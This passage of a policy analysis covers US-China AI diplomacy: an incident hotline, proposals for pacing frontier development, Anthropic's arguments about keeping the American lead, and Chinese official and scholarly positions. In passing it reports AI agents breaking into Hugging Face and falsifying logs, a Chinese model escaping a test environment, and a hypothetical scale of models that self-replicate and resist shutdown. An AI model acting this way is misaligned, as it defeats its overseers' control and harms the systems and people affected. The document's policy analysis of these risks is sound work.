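Washington can explain the accident only if it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, call both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped but recommend starting to build the channel now, because waiting for mature systems could take too long. Even under strict rules, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and AI agents can make incidents harder to notice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, falsified logs. In the hospital case, Beijing might well find out first, so the governments would need to use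 the channel to ask about incidents as well as warn of them.

The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to report. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would count a sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which calls for "an urgent large-scale response". The Chengdu accident endangers lives, but officials could argue about whether one hospital needs a large-scale response. Triolo's likely trigger, an agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission, is much lower. It would cover the moment the agent entered the hospital's network, perhaps hours before any harm, but it would also cover many trivial break-ins. With a high threshold, the staff might wait months for a call and forget how to handle one. Karson and Koh would therefore keep them in practice with regular exchanges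 between emergencies.

The people who answer a call also have to be competent to handle the incident. The existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the officers at either end may not know what an AI agent is doing or how to stop it. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier AI companies, and that the Foreign Ministry run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military channels are more likely to close when relations worsen. In the hospital case, technical staff on both sides could probably handle the first hours alone. If the agent had reached nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA.

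Deciding what to put in the message may be the hardest part. Chinese engineers would want to know which addresses the agent was using, how it got in and whether the company had shut it down. Washington could answer most of this without describing how the company built or trained the model. But the agent might have got in through a software flaw that nobody else knew about. The hospital would need to know about the flaw to protect itself, while American intelligence might prefer to keep it secret. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how both sides protect such information. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and settle accusations and intelligence matters elsewhere.

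Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. It would help if the message included details that Chinese engineers could check, such as the minute when the agent would stop. A record of accurate warnings about smaller incidents would also help. Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, which makes it easier to create but lets either side stay silent when the truth is embarrassing.

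Just before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments had still not publicly settled who would staff the channel, what threshold would trigger an alert, or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Five proposals that point further

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September summit, starts from similar measures but aims at something larger. The Center, a think tank in Washington, did not expect a treaty. It proposed five results for the talks:

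1. A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns.
2. A shared definition, narrow at first, of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require both countries to slow down. Chinese state television had used the phrase to separate real dangers from mere technological competition.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, on how each side uses testing and restrictions to control the pace of development.
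4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping control of models.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

The summit produced a version of the first, and the governments planned a further exchange, but neither side's published text defines a threat that would require a slowdown or sets up a group on pacing. MacCarthy and Schonander would not object to that, because they want any talks on joint regulation to proceed separately. The Center thinks the governments must discuss the subject now. After Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", the Center replied, in effect, that nobody would know whether China would pause until Washington asked.

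The fourth proposal depends least on Chinese goodwill. If American laboratories published their alignment research and Chinese laboratories published nothing, Chinese models might still become safer, which would make Americans safer too. The Center limits the proposal to alignment and control research because it does not want to hand over other American technology. The two may be hard to separate, since methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product.

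### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Supporters of a strict agreement could accept all of these measures and still object that they would not slow the race. A channel helps only after a company has lost control of its AI. A quick call could prevent a crisis if the company's agent can disable a hospital, but if its model can resist every attempt to shut it down, Washington would be telling Beijing about a disaster that neither government could stop. Meanwhile, companies in both countries would keep training more capable models. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

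Talks could even get in the way of a stricter deal. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that both governments may want to talk without acting, whether to look responsible, add an item to a summit document, or stall binding rules. Sheehan, however, thinks talks can slow the race a little, because without information each side assumes the other is taking no precautions. But better information would slow the race only if it was reassuring.

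The usual reply is that narrow safeguards build the institutions and habits that a stricter deal would need. Kimmel says that sharing information can lay a foundation for more ambitious arrangements, and Sisson says the same of a modest agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Some of what a channel requires would clearly carry over, because governments enforcing a slowdown would also need company reporting, a common vocabulary, and technical officials who knew their counterparts. But they would need inspectors in each other's data centres too, and a voluntary channel gives them no practice with inspections.

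The Cold War offers the best historical evidence, and it is mixed. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and in August signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments the previous autumn, probably did more than the hotline to bring about the treaty. The treaty also covered tests that each side could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, for which the two could not agree on inspections.

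*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a later model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Three months later, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The centres carried many of the treaty's notifications, but they are very unlikely to have caused it, because negotiations on those missiles had begun in 1981.

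Evidence from US-China relations is thinner. War on the Rocks dates the first presidential phone link to 1998 and the agreement on a defence line to 2008. The first led to the second, but neither led to limits on weapons, and Beijing has left some calls unanswered. On AI, the 2024 nuclear statement may have helped bring about the broader understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. He also expects the talks to widen. According to the news site ChinaTechNews.com, he told his New York audience that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". Even so, the Shenzhen understanding restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies free to build it.

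People who have negotiated with China are not optimistic. Kimmel asked seven former US officials, and six people from unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result fits the record, since nuclear risk is the one topic on which the governments had already agreed. *Call Me Maybe*, a study by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, found high uncertainty about how well even hotlines work in a crisis.

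This record suggests that small agreements make a larger one easier to carry out once leaders want it, but shows little sign that they create that desire. The larger agreement can also take a long time to follow. The missile treaty that sent American and Soviet inspectors to each other's missile bases came 24 years after the 1963 hotline. If superintelligence could arrive within years, the two governments would have to start negotiating inspections while still learning to use a hotline.

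## The case for keeping the American lead first

Supporters of the American lead want the United States to hold or widen its advantage over China before it accepts any limit on its own development, and they would not rush to negotiate inspections. They argue that with a lead, the United States could bargain from strength and would have time to react if Beijing cheated. The Trump administration, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, all hold some form of this view, but they disagree about what the lead is for. Since September 2026, Amodei has argued that America should also slow down.

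### The lead Trump wants to keep

The administration treats the lead as valuable in itself. Bessent says China is talking about AI because America is ahead, which implies a slowdown would weaken the talks as well as the companies. Trump has repeatedly rejected broad international governance of AI because it could hold America back (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump described such efforts as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

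In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI". Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Taken literally, the first remark rules out any strict agreement, since the purpose of such an agreement is to control AI. The second leaves room for an incident channel and perhaps for shared tests.

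The administration is also building a coalition to protect the American lead. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But Trump has been less strict with China than his language suggests. He has kept controls on the most advanced chips but remains open to selling China some good ones, and by September he had done little to punish smuggling through Southeast Asia. One reason is that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which go into American missiles and drones, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

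None of these statements includes how large a lead Washington would need before accepting limits. A president who values being ahead for its own sake may never think the lead is large enough.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the American lead a clearer purpose. The company expects AI systems that transform economies and armies to exist by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for that year.

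In one scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, Chinese companies cannot match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI around the world, while the Chinese state uses it for surveillance and hacking.

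Like supporters of a strict agreement, Anthropic argues that a close race would make companies test less and governments hesitate to regulate them, but it wants to address this by widening the American lead. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best if America had a large advantage.

The paper also presents evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of thirteen leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, while American models complied with 8%. These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a close race makes laboratories careless. Showing that would require comparing the same laboratories under more and less pressure.

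ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the competition as religious doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence. One important belief is that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Armies have usually taken much longer to absorb new technology. If that remains true of AI, a lead of a few months is worth less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic's two scenarios are also narrow. They differ mainly in whether Washington tightens its controls, and neither includes an agreement that limits both countries.

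### Slowing down while staying ahead

Four months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

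He did not ask for a halt. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices from within. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

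Amodei was just as firm about China in the essay. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. NDTV quotes him urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he restated the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for the incident hotline. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

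### How much caution a lead can buy

Slowing down and staying ahead sound like opposite aims, and a little arithmetic shows how Amodei can hold both. Suppose China reaches each level of capability *L* months after the United States. If American companies take *D* extra months to reach some level, and Chinese companies keep their old pace, the American lead at that level is

*L* − *D*.

Each month of American delay, whether from a pause or a slowdown, shortens the lead by a month. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. If the United States alone took that time, it would end up 3 to 18 months behind China. Even if it first gained the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, it could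 end up anywhere from a year ahead to a year behind.

The plan therefore works only if China slows down too. Beijing might agree to, or chip controls and barriers to distillation might force it to. Amodei included chip controls in an essay about caution because he wants to gain time for America by slowing China. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese companies largely follow American progress, they might also slow down without being forced. Nobody knows how much either the restrictions or a slower American pace would slow China.

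A lead doesn't make companies careful, though. American companies were ahead of China when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor may be only weeks ahead of an American one, and will feel pressure from the American competitor first. Anthropic's May paper concentrates on pressure from China, but Amodei concedes in his essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Without rules at home, the companies could use up the whole lead competing with each other.

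The larger lead may also come too late. Anthropic hoped for a commanding lead by 2028, but Amodei's 6 to 12 months end in September 2027 at the latest. If he is right about the danger, Washington cannot wait for that lead before it acts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government strengthen American leadership while using its dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. These steps would not commit Washington to limits, but it could move faster if it later decided that it wanted them.

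A lead is most clearly useful for protecting against bad faith. Suppose both countries agreed to stop where they were, but China secretly carried on. At its old pace, China would need all of *L* to catch up, so if the United States were a year ahead, it could discover the breach after six months and still be ahead. This is a serious objection to Plan A, because publishing American algorithms would give away much of that lead.

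But China would have no such margin. If the United States secretly broke the agreement, it would immediately extend its lead. A larger American lead makes a deal safer for Washington but more dangerous for Beijing, unless the inspections are good enough to reassure Beijing.

### An offer that looks like containment

Chinese officials and state media reacted to Amodei's essay much as this suggests. KPBS quotes the state-run Global Times calling it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". The Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A newspaper editorial isn't a negotiating position, and less than two weeks later the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. Still, Amodei had asked China to cooperate in a slowdown while asking Washington to keep China behind, and it is hard to imagine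 any Chinese government considering only the first request.

The second request also weakens Anthropic's argument that a large lead would give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing. Leverage works in a negotiation when one side can offer to stop doing something that hurts the other. If Washington intends to keep its chip controls whatever happens, Beijing can't get relief from them by signing an agreement. The most valuable thing America could offer instead is to slow its own AI development, but China would want a slowdown that let it catch up, and a lead "as large as possible" rules that out.

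In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) assumes that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides. This makes better use of a lead because it gives Beijing something to gain by agreeing. It would also require Washington to treat chip controls as negotiable, which Singer and Sheehan reject.

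The threat also has to be credible. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" because of China's rare earths, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If Beijing responded to tighter chip restrictions by restricting exports of those materials and components, both countries' AI industries would slow down without the two governments having reached an agreement.

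### Getting a deal through Washington

Even if a president decided that the lead was large enough and signed a strict agreement, 34 senators could block it as a treaty, because the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so whichever party has the majority after the midterm elections of November 2026 will need many votes from the other. The midterms therefore matter less for a treaty than for ordinary laws.

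A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, made on his own authority or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses. Richard Nixon won Congress's approval in 1972 for the interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Acting alone would be quicker but riskier. A 1961 law forbids the government to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with authority from Congress, and opponents would surely argue that the law covers frontier AI. The next president could also drop an agreement that rested only on his predecessor's signature, and China's leaders would know this.

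Whichever route the president took, making private companies comply would probably require legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it opened private American factories to international inspectors. The United States signed it in January 1993, and the Senate gave its consent in April 1997. Congress did not pass the law governing the inspections, including the warrants needed when an owner refused entry, until October 1998. The process took almost six years even though the main chemical industry association supported the treaty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of American politics to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature.

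The executive branch can move much faster when it wants to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days that month, presumably the same two. Officials can evidently cut off access to a model within days, but a ceiling on development would require them to judge, month after month, what a company may train.

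Washington has not settled how to make such judgments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, such as less than a 1% existential risk per month for each company. A company just under that limit would still run a risk of about 11% over a year, and the assessors would have to agree on how to measure that risk. Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation with audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. If Congress passed something like this, the country would have some of the systems needed for a strict agreement, though Congress would find it much harder to approve Chinese inspectors than American ones.

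In 2026, lawmakers were putting more effort into restraining China. Anthropic reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would be the first to examine a treaty, heard Chhabra (2025) testify that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Lawmakers could support such measures and still support a later deal, and senators could change their minds after a serious accident. But a lawmaker who had just voted to keep China behind would have to explain why China should now be allowed to catch up.

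### What the companies stand to gain and lose

So far, Washington has relied mainly on promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company can therefore leave when compliance becomes expensive, and Beijing could hardly accept the accord as proof of American restraint.

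AI companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Their motives are mixed too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was in the lead and preparing to go public. He allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but asks why the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader. Chip controls would also help Anthropic, because cheap Chinese models threaten to take business from it and OpenAI, as NDTV notes.

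Anthropic says it has to compete at the frontier to pull other companies towards safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts this strategy even if the motives are good. He argues that it also pulls those companies towards superintelligence, and that safety practices at the leading companies are still badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the choice.

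A strict agreement would hurt these companies far more than anything they have endorsed. It could expose their algorithms or stop their progress, and it could eliminate much of the demand for Nvidia's chips. The chemical manufacturers could support inspections because the treaty banned weapons they did not want to sell, whereas a strict AI agreement would limit the AI companies' main product.

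## What Beijing asks for, and who decides there

Chinese officials say less than Americans do about how fast AI should advance, and much more about who may develop it and who writes the rules. They support safety measures and, since 2023, an international institution to govern AI. But when Xi Jinping set out Beijing's position in July 2026, he did not propose that anyone slow down, and he complained about other countries' security policies in his remarks on safety.

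### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke on 17 July at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering of companies, researchers and officials. His premier, Li Qiang, had addressed it the year before. According to the official bilingual text, Xi's four points were that countries should keep AI open and innovative, keep it safe, respect the differences between civilisations, and build a system of global governance.

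On safety, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He later added that governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods would fit these goals easily. A ceiling on development would fit less well, because Xi also said he wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability", which assumes that a country can have both.

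Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had used the horse metaphor differently in 2023, when he warned of a "runaway wild horse" and said humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him in a collection of Chinese statements published by MIRI, an organisation that wants a treaty. A government could accept a stop button and still develop AI at full speed until someone pressed it, so Zhang's position falls far short of the agreed ceiling in Plan A, but he did concede that development might sometimes have to stop.

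Right after calling for human control, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He named no country, but Chinese officials regularly use the first phrase about American export controls. PBS News reported the speech as a rebuke to Washington for its curbs on sharing technology. By this standard, a deal that made AI safer but kept China permanently behind would be unacceptable.

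The ideas of a "right to develop" and a "technology blockade" have long been part of Beijing's position, although Xi did not use either phrase. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. An equal right to develop is compatible with some limits, since a Chinese company under a common ceiling could still catch up with an American one, provided it could get enough chips. An immediate halt would be harder to defend in these terms because the United States would stop with better models, even though both countries would follow the same rule. Plan A therefore fits the demand for equal rights better than MIRI's draft.

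The point about civilisations would affect shared tests. Chinese rules require models to respect the party's political values, so a Chinese safety test may fail a model for an answer that an American would call free speech. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Bessent said in May that Washington would put "U.S. values" into its AI practices and spread them to the world. The two governments could avoid this argument by testing only for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown, and letting each country decide what its models may say about politics.

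Xi's support for open source would be harder to accommodate. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the models further or remove their safeguards. A strict agreement would have to stop companies from publishing their most capable models, or set the ceiling so low that even a modified model would be harmless. There is already evidence of the danger. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

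Open models also bring China influence abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. His essay is not official policy, but if officials share his view, they would see a limit on open models as a commercial and diplomatic loss and would want something in return.

### A new organisation, and the United Nations

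Xi also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had "come into being". China had proposed it a year earlier, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Speakers at the opening ceremony included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). Guterres called the organisation the "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to a UN transcript.

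So far Beijing has presented WAICO mainly as a way to help poorer countries obtain AI. Alongside it, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Nothing he announced would give the organisation inspectors or power over a company's training runs. It could endorse an agreement between Washington and Beijing and perhaps help spread the agreement's benefits, but the two governments would need another body to check compliance.

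China's outreach to developing countries could also complicate a bilateral deal. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and an expert at the conference told Fortune (2026) that he read the speech as a promise of reliability to the developing world. After such a promise, it would be awkward for Xi to agree with Trump on a limit that other countries had to obey. Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a Chinese plan that calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power, with support for developing countries in particular. More data centres in more places would mean more sites to check, and a strict agreement would need those countries to license and declare what China had helped them build.

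Beijing has long wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Its 2023 initiative supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos in January 2025 that China was ready to work out rules under UN auspices and warned against "reckless competition". MIRI reads such statements as openings, and Beijing's stated support for international institutions does go further than the Trump administration's. But supporting a UN process commits Beijing to little while Washington refuses one. If the United States did agree, nearly 200 governments would have to negotiate, and either country could veto enforcement in the Security Council.

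These principles have not stopped Beijing from making bilateral arrangements. It accepted the 2024 nuclear statement and the 2026 incident channel without waiting for the UN. In 1992 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow had largely drafted before taking it to the UN. That treaty gives China and four other countries a status that it denies to everyone else. A deal that Washington and Beijing negotiated privately and then opened to other countries seems compatible with what Beijing says it wants, especially if poorer countries got something from it.

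### The demand for chips

American advocates of narrow safeguards want to keep chips out of the talks. That will be difficult, because Chinese writers treat chips as a test of whether Washington means what it says. Two days after Bessent's November speech in New York, a China Daily editorial pointed out that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The Fudan essay, by three research assistants at the university's centre for AI governance, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity".

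The essay also explains why an offer of chips might not satisfy Beijing. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a good chip but not the newest. Each could buy up to 75,000, for a total of about 750,000. But the American rules gave the US government a share of the sales revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The essay says this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and that Beijing would see accepting the chips as recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. China also depended less on imports than before, since domestic designs made up more than 41% of the AI chips shipped there in 2025.

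This suspicion would also affect a strict agreement. Plan A puts monitoring equipment in data centres, and officials who think American inspectors might tamper with a chip in transit would be unlikely to trust an American device attached to it. They might trust one that engineers from both countries had designed and could take apart.

Still, a strict agreement may be more likely to settle the chip dispute than narrow safeguards. Washington restricts chips largely because China could use them to train better models. If both countries obeyed a ceiling that each could check, more chips would be less useful for getting ahead, though armies would still want them. Narrow safeguards would leave the race as it is and give Washington no new reason to relax its controls.

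### What scholars close to policy would accept

Chinese scholars who advise the government are more specific than its leaders. Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Shortly after the September summit, he proposed that the United States and China develop a common language for AI risk. Choi summarised the proposal for a South Korean news agency, based on a South China Morning Post report, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (roughly, "China proposes to the US a common language of risk").

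Liu doubts that governments can draw a fixed line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology moves quickly. He proposes that they agree on terms and then adjust their response as the danger rises. They would need common answers to three questions: how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share model parameters or core technology, or adopt the other's industrial policy.

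A hypothetical scale shows how this might work. At the first level, a model sometimes deceives its testers, and the company reports it. At the second, a model copies itself to another computer during a test, and the company keeps it off the internet until engineers understand why. At the third, a model copies itself repeatedly and resists shutdown, and the company stops training it and any larger version. Officials in both countries could use the same scale without learning how a company built its model.

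The third level would be a step towards mutual pacing. It closely resembles what the Center for American Progress wanted from the September summit, which was a shared definition of a threat that would require both countries to slow down. But in Choi's account, Liu asks for common criteria and describes no duty to act on them. Even with such a duty, Washington would have to rely on Chinese companies to run the tests honestly, unless it could observe the testing. Liu would also put more of the burden of disclosure on American companies, because they keep most of their leading models closed. This is a fair complaint about weights, but published weights don't show how a model was trained or what a company has not yet released.

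CICIR advises the government but does not speak for it. Given its ties to the ministry, Liu probably would not promote an idea his superiors found unacceptable, though they may only have wanted to see how Americans would react. Even so, it matters that someone in his position treats stopping training as a normal subject for talks between the two governments.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the same Fudan centre, is more concerned with who sets the terms. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, she laid out three conditions, which AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* translates:

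1. Reciprocity. The two sides would exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating models and techniques for finding their weaknesses. China would not accept "being folded passively into" systems of review or compliance "defined unilaterally by the US".
2. A bounded scope. Talks would cover serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. They should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.
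3. Openness. A few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club, and developing countries should have a part.

Her first condition is a problem for Kokotajlo's later idea that Washington should regulate at home and then invite Beijing to match its rules, because China would be adopting rules that Americans had written, however sensible they were. Beijing might accept the same limits if the two governments drafted them together, or if each passed its own law and both agreed that the laws were equivalent. Her second condition conflicts with MIRI's draft, which bans whole areas of research, and with any limit on open models. She clearly accepts talks about loss of control, but that doesn't mean she would accept a ceiling on development.

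The scholars disagree about red lines. Liu thinks abstract ones won't work, while Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers mutually acceptable red lines essential. Sun would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and turn it into detailed procedures for assessing risk. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Li also wants red lines, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* (roughly, "why safety red lines are needed"). Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, suggests limiting military uses, no longer cutting off supply chains, and creating a multilateral framework that could "cap" the intensity of competition. She also thinks China and the United States are at the same stage of development, so she is unlikely to see a deal as a rescue for the weaker side.

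The nuclear comparisons Americans like to use may also be less persuasive in China. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *国际政治研究* ("The Journal of International Studies") that such comparisons overlook how AI differs from nuclear technology and reduce a complicated world to two rivals. Their argument counts against copying Cold War treaties, though not against limits in general. But an American negotiator who opened with the example of missile inspections could find that Chinese advisers had already rejected it.

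These scholars would generally accept the first two steps of the ladder and discuss some conditions for the third. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow topics where the two countries' interests overlap. None of these proposals includes foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

### Who would decide

Xi would decide with the small group of party leaders around him. The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee is the highest regular decision-making body, and party commissions coordinate the ministries on foreign affairs, national security, cyberspace, and science and technology. The ministry's account of the Shanghai conference lists three senior leaders who accompanied Xi: Cai Qi, who runs the party's central office; Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology; and Wang Yi, who directs foreign policy. All three would probably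 see a draft agreement before Xi approved it.

China's national legislature would have to ratify an important treaty, but it would not refuse one that Xi had signed. Beijing therefore has no equivalent of the 34 senators who could block a treaty in Washington. This is convenient for an American president, but also worrying, because no Chinese institution could stop the leadership from abandoning the treaty either. Plan A expects a deal in 2029, when the party leader will be either Xi, in his fourth term, or a successor who did not negotiate it.

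Below the leadership, each institution would handle part of a deal, and none has authority over all of it.

| Institution | Likely part in a deal | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign Ministry | Negotiating the text and answering American questions about compliance | No direct power over AI companies |
| Ministry of State Security | Judging the risk of espionage and vetting any foreign visitors | A strong interest in keeping foreigners out |
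| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Counting chips and data centres, setting technical standards | Also responsible for making the industry grow |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Overseeing research programmes and research ethics | Little control over training inside private companies |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registering models, testing them and collecting incident reports | Experience mainly with services that reach the public |
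| People's Liberation Army | Declaring military AI and military computers | Answers to the party's military commission and not to civilian ministries |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Technical talks with foreign safety institutes | No power to compel a company |

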